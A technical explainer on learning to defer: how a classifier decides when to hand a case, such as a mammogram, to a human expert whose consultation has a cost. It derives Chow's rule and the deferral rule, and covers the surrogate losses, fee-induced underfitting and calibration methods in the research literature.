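# Learning to defer to human experts when consultation has a cost

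## Handing a decision to a human expert

Learning to defer is a branch of machine learning in which a system decides, case by case, whether to act on its own answer or hand the case to a human expert. The system learns when to defer from past cases where both the expert's answer and the correct answer are known. Much of the research is aimed at medicine, content moderation or criminal justice, where experts do not have time to review every case and mistakes do real harm. The field grew out of classification with a reject option, which dates back to the character-reading machines of the 1950s.

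In breast cancer screening, a clinic takes a mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast, to decide whether the woman should come back for more tests. The image is the input. A model trained on earlier images can decide whether to recall her, and so can a radiologist, who may have information that the model never had, such as her medical history. The correct answer becomes known later, from a biopsy or from a long follow-up in which no cancer appears. A wrong decision has a cost, and so does asking the radiologist, because the clinic pays a consultation fee whether or not the reading is right. In one scenario of *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness of AI-assisted digital mammography* (2025), an outside company charges €4.8 for each examination it reads.

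Dividing the work this way can be more accurate than either the radiologist or the model alone. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (2022) simulated it on archived mammograms, 4,463 with cancers that screening had found and 100,055 that follow-up had shown to be normal. On its own, the model's sensitivity (the share of cancers it found) was 2.6 percentage points below the radiologist's, and its specificity (the share of healthy women it cleared) was 2.0 points below. When the model decided 63.0% of the images and left the rest to the radiologist, sensitivity was 2.6 points above the radiologist's and specificity 1.0 point above. A less accurate model can help only if it errs on different images from the radiologist, and the practical problem is identifying those images in advance. The simulation used old readings, so it cannot show how radiologists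 would behave if a model decided most of their cases.

### Loss, expected loss and probability estimates

A loss is a number that measures how bad an outcome is. The simplest, the zero-one loss, is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Other scales suit other problems, so a clinic might assign a loss of 20 to a missed cancer and 1 to a needless recall.

The truth is unknown when the system makes a decision, so it has to use the expected loss, which is the average of the possible losses weighted by their probabilities. The model's confidence determines the expected loss by itself only when all mistakes are equally bad. Suppose the chance of cancer in an image is 3%. Under the zero-one loss, the answer "no cancer" has an expected loss of 0.03, while a recall has one of 0.97. On the clinic's scale, "no cancer" has an expected loss of 0.03 × 20 = 0.6, while a recall has one of 0.97 × 1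 = 0.97. "No cancer" is still the better answer, but by a much smaller margin, although the model is 97% sure of it in both cases.

The 3% is itself an estimate. A typical classifier computes a score for each possible answer, then converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to one. These numbers are accurate probabilities only if they match how often each answer is correct. For example, of all the images given a 3% chance of cancer, about three in a hundred should turn out to show it. The conversion does not guarantee this. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) notes that such probabilities are hard to estimate, especially with deep neural networks, the kind of model now used to read most images.

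### Chow's rule

Chow (1957) gave the oldest answer to when a machine should decline to answer. He was designing a system to recognise printed characters. He assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct readings, and looked for the system with the lowest expected risk. In a second paper, in 1970, he worked out the trade-off between the error rate and the rejection rate.

Chow's rule is to reject a case when the expected loss of the best available answer is greater than a fixed cost of rejecting. With the zero-one loss, that means rejecting whenever the chance of error exceeds the cost, *c*. In an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), *c* is 0.2 and there are two possible labels, so the system answers only when one label has a probability above 0.8. If the likelier label has a probability of 0.7, answering has an expected loss of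 0.3, which is more than the 0.2 for rejecting. At 0.9, the expected loss of answering falls to 0.1, so answering is better. Because the decision on one case doesn't affect the others, choosing the action with the lower expected loss each time also gives the lowest expected total. With two labels and a cost of 0.5 or more, rejecting never lowers the expected loss, because the likelier label is wrong at most half the time.

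Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, derived a bound that gives a rough estimate of the expert's workload. The model rejects a case only when its chance of error exceeds *c*, the cost of rejection, so the share of cases it rejects cannot exceed its error rate without rejection, divided by *c*. If a model would err on 5% of all cases without rejection and *c* is 0.2, it rejects at most a quarter of them. Raising *c* lowers this limit, but the model then makes more errors.

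Chow's rule is optimal when the true probabilities are known, but in practice they are only estimated. An estimation error changes the decision only if it moves a case across the threshold, so mistaking 0.88 for 0.96 has no effect when both are on the same side. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections once the estimates contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class to correct this. Chow's rule is still treated as the ideal, and *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) uses it as the definition of optimal rejection.

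### Selective prediction and coverage

Chow's rule needs a value for *c* on the same scale as the cost of an error, which can be hard to supply. The Swedish analysis, for example, measures money in euros and health in quality-adjusted life years, which weight each year of life by how healthy it is. In the scenario with the least human reading, the model alone handled the low-risk images and one radiologist read the others. This saved €29,376 in screening costs but cut the programme's health gain from 10.8 quality-adjusted life years to 5.2. To set *c*, someone has to decide how many euros a quality-adjusted life year is worth.

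Selective prediction describes a system by two quantities, and the designer does not have to specify the cost of consultation. Coverage is the share of cases that the system answers itself, which was 63.0% in the mammogram simulation. Selective risk is its average loss on those cases. The designer fixes one quantity and optimises the other, for example by seeking the lowest selective risk at a coverage of at least 60%, or the greatest coverage at which the system errs on no more than 1% of the cases it answers. Geifman and El-Yaniv applied this approach to image recognition in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017). The user chooses a level of risk, and the method finds a threshold that keeps the network's risk below it, with at most a one in a thousand chance that the guarantee fails.

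*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) proves that setting a cost for rejection and fixing the share of cases the system answers lead to the same kind of rule. The system ranks cases by expected loss, answers those below a threshold, and defers those above it, with a random draw if several cases tie exactly at the threshold. The two approaches differ only in how they set the threshold. Suppose a clinic wants the model to answer 600 of 1,000 images, and the 600th safest has a 4% chance of error. This target is equivalent to setting the cost of rejection at 0.04, even though the clinic never stated a cost.

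### The expert's own errors

Neither approach accounts for what happens to a case after the system rejects it. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, point out that the classical framework assumes a constant cost of deferring, and that selective prediction assumes there is no expert. These assumptions are reasonable when a rejected case goes unanswered, but someone still has to read a mammogram that the model rejects.

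Suppose the model is 70% sure of its answer on each of two images. The radiologist is right 95% of the time on images like the first, but only 60% of the time on images like the second, which might show unusually dense tissue. With *c* at 0.2, Chow's rule sends her both. This lowers the chance of error from 30% to 5% on the first image but raises it from 30% to 40% on the second, even though the clinic has paid to consult her. No other value of *c* helps, because the model is equally confident about both images, so any threshold treats them the same way. The example is plausible: Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Paradigms for Hybrid Decision-Making Systems*, a survey of the field, warn that a case that is hard for the machine may be just as hard for the human.

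Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, dealt with this by putting the expert's errors into the quantity that the system minimises in training, and gave the method the name "learning to defer". Their paper, which appeared at a conference in 2018, describes a model that can either answer or pass. If it passes, a decision-maker whom the designer does not control gives the answer, possibly with extra information. Let *s* be 0 when the system decides and 1 when it passes. Rejection learning, the training method built on a fixed cost of rejection, adds up over all past cases

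(1 − *s*) × (model's loss) + *s* × *c*

whereas learning to defer adds up

(1 − *s*) × (model's loss) + *s* × (expert's loss + fee).

This small change replaces a constant with a quantity that varies from case to case, and the system can learn how it varies by comparing the expert's past decisions with the truth. If the expert's loss is the same everywhere, the bracket is a constant and the two sums agree, so the older method is a special case of the new one. For a radiologist who errs on 5% of images of every kind, with a fee of 0.02, learning to defer becomes Chow's rule with *c* at 0.07. Madras and his co-authors give the example of a model that is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment. Rejection learning would pass those cases to the doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should answer despite its low confidence.

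The experiments used two sets of records. The first, COMPAS, covered criminal defendants, and the task was to predict who would reoffend. The second came from a health insurance setting, and the task was to predict whether patients had other serious illnesses. Data on real decision-makers were hard to get, so the experts were simulated with neural networks that had a piece of information the model lacked. These simulated experts had error rates of 24% on the defendants and 16% on the patients, compared with 29% and 21% for a model working alone.

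In the most telling trial, the researchers made the simulated expert unreliable for defendants below the average age by flipping its predictions with a probability of 30%. This left the expert less accurate overall than the model. At every rate of deferral, the system that had learned to defer was more accurate than one that had learned only to reject. It deferred more often on older defendants, for whom the expert was reliable, and less often on younger ones. The best versions were also more accurate than either the expert or the model alone, so an expert who was worse on average was still worth consulting on the right cases. With rejection learning, deferring the first tenth of cases helped the system little more than deferring the last tenth.

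The test conditions were favorable, though. The expert's weakness depended on age, which was one of the model's inputs, whereas real experts may be weak in ways that no recorded feature captures. On the COMPAS data, the expert's extra information was whether the defendant had gone on to reoffend violently, which reveals the correct answer for those who had. The experiments show that a system can find and use a clear pattern in an expert's errors, but they provide little evidence about how often human experts have such patterns.

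In *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts*, Mao, Mohri and Zhong credit Madras and his co-authors with the first framework for learning to defer. They define the cost of consulting an expert as the expert's error plus a fixed amount, β, for the consultation itself. The deferral loss is the system's error if the system decides, or the expert's error plus β if it defers. A deferral rule determines, for each case, whether the system defers. A good rule defers only when the expert's expected error plus β is less than the system's own expected error.

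A measure of the model's uncertainty can still be useful when the system already has information about the expert. In *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022) added such a measure to a system that had learned to defer, and tested it on chest X-rays showing pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. With the measure, the system deferred 36% of patients, compared with 69% without it. Both versions reached an F1 score of 0.96, which combines the share of sick patients a system finds with the share of flagged patients who are sick.

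All these methods assume that each case has a right answer, which a biopsy or the passage of time will eventually reveal. Some choices may not have one. If one treatment offers a longer life and another offers an easier life, it may be that neither is better and that they are not equally good either. It is a separate question whether methods designed for uncertainty about the right answer can also determine when a system should hand over such a choice.

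## When deferring is worth its price

The deferral loss is the system's error if the system decides, and the expert's error plus the consultation fee, β, if it defers. With the zero-one loss and β at 0.10, the loss on a deferred case is 0.10 if the expert is right and 1.10 if she is wrong.

### Deriving the rule

Let *m* be the chance that the model is wrong on a case, given everything the system can observe about it, and let *e* be the chance that the expert is wrong. With *s* at 0 if the system decides and 1 if it defers, the expected deferral loss is

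(1 − *s*) × *m* + *s* × (*e* + β).

Multiplying this out and collecting the terms that contain *s* gives

*m* + *s* × (*e* + β − *m*).

The first term is the same whatever the system does. The second is zero if the system keeps the case, and *e* + β − *m* if it defers. Deferring therefore lowers the expected loss only when *e* + β − *m* is negative, which means

*m* > *e* + β.

The system should defer if and only if the model's expected error exceeds the expert's expected error plus the fee, except in an exact tie, when either choice is optimal. The total expected loss is the sum of the expected losses in each case, and the system can set *s* separately for each case, so no other rule that uses the same information has a lower expected total.

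*When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) derived the rule this way for a cascade, in which a small model can pass a case to a larger one that costs more to run. Here the larger model is the expert, and β is the cost of running it. Mozannar and Sontag had already proved the version without a fee, in which the system defers whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model.

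The rule is equivalent to *m* − *e* > β, so the expected gain in accuracy must exceed the consultation cost. Even a perfect expert therefore isn't worth asking when the model's chance of error is below β. Jitkrittum and colleagues also show that a wrong decision about deferring adds exactly the difference between *m* and *e* + β to the expected loss, so mistakes on close cases add little.

### Three cases

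Suppose that β is 0.10 and that the system has accurate estimates of *m* and *e* for three mammograms.

| Image | Model's error | Expert's error | Expert's error plus fee | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.22 | Defer |
| B | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.22 | Keep |
| C | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.55 | Keep |

On image A, asking the radiologist lowers the chance of error by 0.18, which is more than the fee. On image B, she is still more accurate than the model, but only by 0.03, which is less than the fee. Image C might be too blurred for anyone to read. She and the model would then both do little better than a coin toss, so the clinic would pay the fee for little gain in accuracy.

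A confidence threshold can't produce these three choices, because any threshold that defers image A also defers image C. Deferring both gives a total expected loss of 0.92, which is worse than the 0.90 from using the model alone. Deferring only A lowers the total to 0.82.

Jitkrittum and colleagues deliberately created cases like image C. They gave random labels to the training images in 10 or 25 of the 100 classes in a photograph collection, so that neither a small network nor a larger one could learn those classes. A confidence threshold kept sending these images to the larger network, which did no better on them. Rules trained to predict the difference between the two networks were more accurate than the threshold over a wide range of deferral rates.

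The threshold did well in other conditions. It is optimal whenever ranking cases by *m* gives the same order as ranking them by *m* − *e*, for example when the expert is equally reliable on every case. In another experiment, the second network was trained on every available photograph of dogs and a varying share of the other photographs. When it was trained on all of them, taking the second network's confidence into account improved little on a plain threshold. When it was trained on only 2% or 4% of the photographs without dogs, the improvement was large, because the threshold also sent it pictures of things it had barely learned.

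### Unequal errors and variable fees

The derivation doesn't depend on an error having a loss of 1, so *m* and *e* can be expected losses on any scale. On the clinic's scale of 20 for a missed cancer and 1 for a needless recall, the model's answer of "no cancer" had an expected loss of 0.60 on an image with a 3% chance of cancer. Suppose that on images like this one the radiologist misses a quarter of the cancers and recalls 5% of the healthy women. Her expected loss is 0.03 × 0.25 × 20 for missed cancers plus 0.97 × 0.05 × 1 for needless recalls, or about 0.20. Adding a consultation fee of 0.10 brings the total for deferring to 0.30, half the model's expected loss, so deferring is the better choice.

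The radiologist is wrong on 5.6% of such images and the model on 3%, so under the zero-one loss the system would keep the image even if her time were free. But it should defer, because her errors are mostly needless recalls, while every error the model makes is a missed cancer. To apply the rule, the system needs separate estimates of how often she misses cancers and how often she raises false alarms.

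Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, point out that most earlier methods were built for the zero-one loss and do not apply directly when some errors cost more than others. Their method lets the cost of an error vary between cases, as it does in fraud detection, their application. If an error on a case costs *k*, the system should defer when *k* × (*m* − *e*) is greater than β, where *m* and *e* are again the model's and the expert's chances of error. Image B, with its gain of 0.03, becomes worth deferring if an error on it costs 4, since 4 × 0.03 is 0.12, which is greater than β. Image C is never worth deferring, whatever an error on it costs, because deferring brings no gain. Mao and colleagues also allow a weight on the expert's errors alone, so that the same mistake can count for more or less when the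 expert makes it.

Fees can also vary from case to case, since a thick file takes longer to read than a thin one. Mozannar and Sontag note that their analysis easily accommodates this. If the system knows the fee for a case before it asks, it compares *m* with *e* plus that fee. The fee may also cover more than the expert's time. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can buy extra information for the expert, such as a retrieved passage of text. Buying it for a given expert is worthwhile only if it is expected to reduce her error by more than it costs.

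### Where the fee comes from

The simplest way to set β is to divide the bill for a consultation by the cost of an error. At the €4.8 per examination in the Swedish analysis, β is 0.10 if a wrong reading costs the clinic €48, and 0.01 if it costs €480. The same bill can therefore justify more frequent consultation when errors cost more.

Time can serve as the common unit instead of money. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) does this with an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, in which consultants worked on a task chosen to be beyond GPT-4's abilities. Those without the model took 37.7 minutes on average and were right 84.5% of the time. Those given the model and an overview of how to prompt it took 26.2 minutes and were right 60.0% of the time. They saved 11.5 minutes per answer but made 24.5 more errors per hundred answers, so using the model saved time overall only if correcting a wrong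 answer took less than about 47 minutes. A consultation fee can also be expressed in time. If a wrong answer takes 50 minutes to correct and a consultation takes five, β is 0.10.

The expert's working time is only part of the cost. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model a person who oversees several AI agents, each of which may need a missing detail, such as the longest acceptable delivery time for a purchase. They assign separate costs to interrupting the person, to the time she takes to answer, and to each period in which the task remains unfinished. Suppose these costs are 0.01, 0.03 and 0.015. If the person is available in a quarter of all periods, an answer takes four periods on average. For an agent that can do nothing else while it waits, the total cost is then 0.01 + 0.03 + 4 × 0.015 = 0.10, of which 0.06 comes from waiting. An agent with other work to do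 loses less by waiting, and Wang and colleagues show that having such work can make it better to ask sooner.

Sometimes the designer doesn't estimate these costs but adjusts β until the system defers as often as the organisation wants. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, every limit on the deferral rate corresponds to some fee, just as a coverage target corresponds to some cost of rejection. Such a fee is a shadow price that measures the scarcity of the expert's time rather than her pay. Alves and colleagues object that a constant fee set in advance is a poor way to control workload when staff work different schedules and take days off.

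### What happens as the fee rises

Raising the consultation fee β never makes deferring a case more worthwhile. Image A is worth deferring at any fee below 0.18 and image B at any fee below 0.03, so as β rises, the system drops the least useful consultations first.

*Learning-to-Defer in Non-Stationary Time Series via Switching State-Space Models* (Montreuil, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on a series of temperatures from Jena, Germany. In each of 1,800 rounds, the system could issue its own forecast without a fee or use a forecast from one of four other programs for a fee. The loss was the squared error in forecasting a rescaled temperature, so these fees are not comparable with the 0.10 used above. In the table, the forecast error is the average total cost minus the average fee charged.

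| Fee | Rounds with a consultation | Forecast error | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 0.40 | 75.3% | 2.54 | 2.84 |
| 0.80 | 60.6% | 2.59 | 3.08 |
| 1.60 | 39.9% | 2.68 | 3.32 |
| 3.20 | 13.7% | 3.31 | 3.75 |
| 6.40 | 0% | 4.18 | 4.18 |

When the fee rose from 0 to 0.80, the system dropped about two-fifths of its consultations, but its forecast error grew by less than 4%. Most of the increase in error came at higher fees, when the system began to drop consultations that would have greatly improved its forecasts. At a fee of 6.40 it stopped consulting the experts, and its cost was 4.18, less than half the 8.90 it would have incurred by consulting every time. However, the experts were programs, and the system had an archive of all their past forecasts, a complete record of the kind human experts rarely leave.

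At the other extreme, a model may defer every case if the fee is very low. In *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), a classifier did this when the fee was below 0.05. At higher fees, it kept more cases and became less accurate, but it was still more accurate than a similar model that could not defer.

### What the rule assumes

Someone must eventually be able to score both the model and the expert against a correct answer. There may be no correct answer when the choice is between a longer life and an easier one.

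Consulting the expert must also not change the correct answer. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) states this condition explicitly, with the example that a forecast does not affect the weather. The paper drops a different assumption, that the system uses the expert's answer exactly as given. A forecaster whose predictions are always a few degrees too high has a large error, so the rule above might never consult her, but her forecasts become valuable once the system learns to subtract the excess. In the paper's tests on four data streams, a system that learned such corrections had a lower total cost than seven systems that used the answers unchanged.

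Errors and fees need a common scale, but only their ratio affects decisions. If a clinic doubles both the fee and the penalty for every error, all its decisions stay the same. The clinic can set the fee by tuning β to a target deferral rate, but it still has to choose the 20-to-1 ratio between the penalties for a missed cancer and a needless recall.

The system must also be able to estimate the expert's accuracy on each kind of case from her past decisions. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) notes that the field's theoretical guarantees generally assume that the necessary data is available. Many methods for teams of experts need every member's opinion on every training case, but real records often contain only one. Alves and colleagues work around this by training a single model on the whole team's decisions, with the expert's identity as one of its inputs. More records do not help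 if the expert's errors follow no pattern that the system can detect. The best estimate of *e* is then her average error rate, and the rule reduces to a confidence threshold. The system may also find patterns that are not real. In one of Jitkrittum and colleagues' experiments with the dog specialist, even a small network trained to predict the gain from deferring could fit its training images closely and then do badly on new ones.

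Finally, the derivation assumes that deferring one case does not change the costs of the others. This fails when cases compete for the same person. Wang and colleagues describe two coding agents with questions for one developer. One agent needs to know which time zone defines a business day, and the other needs to know whether a customer can combine two discounts. Answering either question delays the other, and Wang and colleagues prove that no policy that considers each task on its own is optimal in general. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) likewise models the cost of deferring as dependent on the current state of the system when experts have limited capacity. The expert's accuracy can also change. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models it as improving at first with practice and then declining with fatigue. If a day's work raises the radiologist's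 chance of error on images like A from 0.12 to 0.25, the system should defer such an image in the morning and keep it in the evening.

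## Training a system to defer

The optimal rule depends on the model's and the expert's chances of error on each case, but a clinic can't look these up. The system has to learn which images to defer on from the clinic's records of past mammograms.

Minimising the total deferral loss on the records directly isn't feasible for neural networks, so researchers minimise a substitute, called a surrogate loss. The choice of surrogate matters most when consultation has a cost, because a surrogate that works well without a cost can damage the model once there is one.

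### Why the deferral loss is hard to minimise

A neural network computes a score for each possible action, and the system takes the action with the highest score. Training changes the network's internal numbers in small steps. At each step, an algorithm calculates how a slight change to each number would affect the loss, then moves all the numbers in the direction that lowers the loss.

Suppose an image shows cancer, and the network gives a score of 2.0 to "no cancer", 1.2 to "cancer" and 1.5 to "defer". The system answers "no cancer", so its loss is 1. Raising the "defer" score to 1.9 would bring the system closer to deferring, but its answer and loss would stay the same. When the score passes 2.0, the system defers to the radiologist, who read this image correctly, and the loss drops to the fee of 0.10. The deferral loss is therefore flat almost everywhere, with a few sudden jumps, so the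 algorithm can't tell from small changes in the scores which way to adjust them.

A surrogate loss changes smoothly with the scores, so every small improvement lowers it. It must also favour the same decisions as the deferral loss, or training will optimise the system for the wrong task. Mozannar and Sontag found that the loss Madras and his co-authors used lacks this second property, and proposed the first surrogate that has it for any number of classes.

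### One extra output

One method treats deferring as one more class. If there are K possible answers, the network has K + 1 outputs, and the last one stands for "defer". The standard softmax function converts the network's scores into outputs that add up to one. The system defers when the "defer" output is the largest.

Each of the K + 1 actions has a cost on each past case, which the records reveal. The method gives an action a weight equal to the highest cost of any action minus the action's own cost, so better actions have larger weights. The surrogate loss is the sum, over all the actions, of

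−(highest cost − cost of the action) × log(output for the action).

Ordinary classifiers use the same formula with a weight of 1 on the correct class and 0 on the rest. This standard loss, called cross-entropy, is near zero when the output for the correct class is near 1, and grows without limit as that output approaches 0.

Without a fee, the correct class costs 0 and every wrong class costs 1. Deferring costs 0 if the expert was right and 1 if she was wrong. When she was wrong, the surrogate is

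−log(output for the correct class),

and when she was right, it is

−log(output for the correct class) − log(output for "defer").

For example, a system might output 0.4 for "cancer", 0.4 for "no cancer" and 0.2 for "defer" on an image that shows cancer. The surrogate loss is 0.92 if the radiologist was wrong and 2.53 if she was right. In the second case, a training step raises both the "cancer" output and the "defer" output, since either action would have been correct.

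Over many cases, these pushes together produce the optimal rule. Among images that look alike to the model, the average weight on each class is its probability, and that on "defer" is the expert's accuracy. The surrogate is lowest when the outputs are proportional to these weights. For an image with a 70% chance of cancer and a radiologist who is right 95% of the time, the weights are 0.70, 0.30 and 0.95. They add up to 1.95, so the best outputs are 0.36 for "cancer", 0.15 for "no cancer" and 0.49 for "defer", and the system defers. If the radiologist is right only 60% of the time, the best outputs are 0.44 for "cancer" and 0.38 for "defer", and the system answers by itself.

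The method is easy to adopt because it needs only one more output and a different loss. One recorded expert answer per case is enough, and nobody has to estimate the expert's accuracy beforehand. Mozannar and Sontag also offer an optional setting, α, which multiplies the weight on the correct class in cases that the expert got right. Setting α below 1 makes the model concentrate on the cases the expert gets wrong. Verma and Nalisnick (2022) point out in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* that this can improve results in practice, but that the method provably leads to the optimal rule only when α is 1.

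### How a fee distorts training

When the expert is wrong, a fee of β raises the cost of deferring to 1 + β, the highest of any action. The weight on the correct class then rises from 1 to 1 + β, and the weight on each wrong class rises from 0 to β. Training therefore rewards the model for putting some probability on answers known to be false.

The reward for each wrong class is small, but there may be many wrong classes. In a problem with 100 classes and a fee of 0.1, the correct class has a weight of 1.1 and each of the 99 wrong classes has a weight of 0.1. The wrong classes together account for 9.9 of the total weight of 11. The best output for the correct class is then 1.1 / 11, or 0.10, even when the answer is obvious from the image.

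The table gives the best outputs for such an unambiguous image when the expert is wrong and the fee is 0.1.

| Classes | Output for the correct class | Output for each wrong class | Total for wrong classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.917 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| 10 | 0.550 | 0.050 | 0.450 |
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.009 | 0.900 |
| 1,000 | 0.011 | 0.001 | 0.989 |

The correct class still has the largest output in every row, 11 times that of any wrong class, so a perfectly trained network would make the right decisions. But training uses a limited number of examples, and with 100 classes the network has to learn a difference of 0.09 between the correct class and each wrong one, compared with 1 without a fee. Small errors in training can easily give a wrong class the largest output. The risk is small for a mammogram system with two possible answers, but it could be serious for a system that chooses among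 hundreds of diagnoses.

Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2022) discovered the problem in *Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*. Their formula for the best output for a class with probability p is (p + β) / (1 + Kβ). For the correct class in the example, this is (1 + 0.1) / (1 + 10), which is again 0.10. They compare the effect to label smoothing, which deliberately moves a little probability from the correct class to the others to stop a model from becoming overconfident. Here the smoothing is unintended and very heavy.

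They confirmed the effect on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, with a small network as the model and a larger one as the expert. As they raised the fee from 0 towards 1, the small network became much less accurate even on the photographs it had trained on, a failure known as underfitting. Its outputs also spread more evenly over the classes, as the formula predicts. At high fees, where the system defers little, the combined system was significantly less accurate than the same small network with ordinary training and no expert.

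The original method underfits only on cases that the expert gets wrong, which are the cases where the system most needs an accurate model. Narasimhan and his co-authors used the same highest cost, 1 + β, for every case, while the original method takes the highest cost separately for each case. When the expert is right, deferring costs only β, so the highest cost is 1 and the wrong classes have no weight.

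### Leaving the fee out until the end

Narasimhan and colleagues proposed two remedies, both of which leave the consultation fee out of the classifier's training. They call these methods post-hoc because the system learns or adjusts its deferral rule after the classifier is trained.

In threshold correction, the network trains without a fee and estimates the model's and the expert's chances of error for each case. The fee applies only when the system is in use, when it defers if the model's estimated chance of error exceeds the expert's by more than the fee, β. The clinic can therefore change the fee without retraining. Inaccurate estimates make the deferral decisions worse, but only by a limited amount. If the model's probabilities were exact and the estimate of the expert's error were off by 0.03 on average, the expected deferral loss would be at most 0.06 above the minimum.

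The other remedy freezes the classifier and trains only the "defer" score. On each past case, the loss pushes this score up with a weight of 1 if the model was wrong, and down with a weight equal to the expert's error plus the fee. With a suitable surrogate, the score converts into a number between 0 and 1 that approaches

*m* / (*m* + *e* + β),

where *m* and *e* are the chances of error of the model and the expert. This exceeds one half exactly when *m* is greater than *e* + β. For the three mammograms A, B and C of the previous section it comes to 0.58, 0.41 and 0.45, so the system defers image A and keeps the other two, as it should.

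Many training records can give this method little or no information about when to defer. *Learning to Defer for Causal Discovery with Imperfect Experts* (2025) shows that with one expert and no fee, the task reduces to predicting whether the model or the expert is right in cases where exactly one of them is. If the model was wrong on 80 of 1,000 images and the radiologist on 60, including 20 that both got wrong, then exactly one of them was right on 100 images. Only those 100 contain any information about when to defer. With a fee, each of the other 900 adds a small push of β towards keeping the case.

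Narasimhan and his co-authors ran tests on CIFAR-10 (ten classes), CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, using as experts networks trained on only some of the classes, such as the dogs in ImageNet. Both remedies gave higher accuracy than training with the fee at most rates of deferral, especially when the system deferred few cases. Threshold correction did slightly better on these photographs. On artificial data, training the "defer" score worked better because the model could draw only straight boundaries between classes and so could not produce reliable probabilities.

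With post-hoc methods, however, any fault in the classifier carries over to the finished system. *Mitigating Underfitting in Learning to Defer with Consistent Losses* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) therefore returns to training everything together, with a new loss that reduces the underfitting caused by fees. *When More Experts Hurt* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) finds that having many experts can also cause underfitting, even without a fee.

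### Estimating how often the expert is right

When consulting the expert is free, the system only has to determine whether the expert is more likely to be right than the model. Estimates that are far too high or too low can still rank the two correctly. When there is a fee, the system also has to determine whether the difference is large enough to justify it, so the estimates have to be calibrated, meaning that they match how often the expert is right.

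The softmax method does not provide this. For an expert with accuracy *a*, the best "defer" output is *a* / (1 + *a*), so dividing the output by one minus the output recovers the accuracy. An output of 0.487, for instance, gives the 95% of the earlier example. The best output never exceeds 0.5, even for a perfect expert, but a real network can output 0.6, for which the formula gives an accuracy of 150%.

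Verma and Nalisnick simulated an expert who was right 75% of the time on five of the classes in CIFAR-10 and 20% of the time on the other five. The estimate of the expert's accuracy was above 100% on 39.4% of the test images. After they capped the estimates at 100%, the estimates still differed from the expert's actual accuracy by 7.58 percentage points on average.

When there is a fee, estimating the radiologist's accuracy at 100% can make the system defer when it should keep the image. On image B, the model's chance of error is 0.15, the radiologist's is 0.12 and the fee is 0.10. The expected loss is therefore 0.15 if the system keeps the image and 0.22 if it defers. With an estimate of zero for the radiologist's chance of error, the system calculates the loss from deferring as 0.10 and defers.

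Verma and Nalisnick replaced the softmax with one-versus-all training, which splits the task into K + 1 separate yes-or-no questions. For each class, the network estimates the chance that the class is correct. For the "defer" output, it estimates the chance that the expert is right, and the surrogate raises this estimate on cases she got right and lowers it on cases she got wrong. Each estimate lies between 0 and 1, but together they need not sum to 1. The system still acts on the highest estimate.

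With the same simulated expert, the average calibration gap fell from 7.58 to 3.01 percentage points. Verma and Nalisnick also tested the method on 10,015 photographs of skin lesions, with a simulated expert that used information the model lacked, such as the patient's age. The estimates of the expert's error were again much closer to the truth. The method still classified skin lesions, galaxies and offensive posts at least as accurately as its competitors.

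However, the original form of one-versus-all training does not include a fee, and when Narasimhan and colleagues added one, wrong classes again received credit and the model again underfitted. The separate estimates for the classes also need not add up to one, and may be poor when there are many classes. For threshold correction, Narasimhan and colleagues therefore used softmax for the classes and a one-versus-all output for the expert. An alternative is to modify the softmax itself. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024), in *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer*, credit Cao and colleagues with an asymmetric version that yields valid probabilities.

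### What a surrogate can guarantee

Researchers judge surrogates mainly by whether minimising them also minimises the deferral loss. There are two common versions of this property.

A surrogate loss is Bayes-consistent if minimizing it also minimizes the deferral loss, given unlimited data and a system that can represent any rule. The softmax and one-versus-all losses are both Bayes-consistent. This does not conflict with the underfitting that fees cause in practice, where data and flexibility are limited.

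A surrogate is realizable H-consistent if minimising it over H, the set of available models, finds a system with a deferral loss of zero whenever H contains one. H might be all networks of a certain size, or all rules that separate cases with a straight line. There is no guarantee when H contains no such system. Realizable H-consistency and Bayes consistency do not imply each other.

The softmax loss shows how the surrogate can differ from the deferral loss. When the model and the expert are both right, the deferral loss is zero whether or not the model defers. But the surrogate adds the negative logarithms of two outputs, one for the correct class and one for "defer", which can't both be close to 1. If the model answers confidently without deferring, with outputs of 0.99 and 0.01, the surrogate is 4.62. If it splits its output equally, the surrogate is 1.39, the lowest possible value. Training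 therefore penalises confident systems that make no mistakes, and may move a limited model away from a perfect solution to reduce the penalty.

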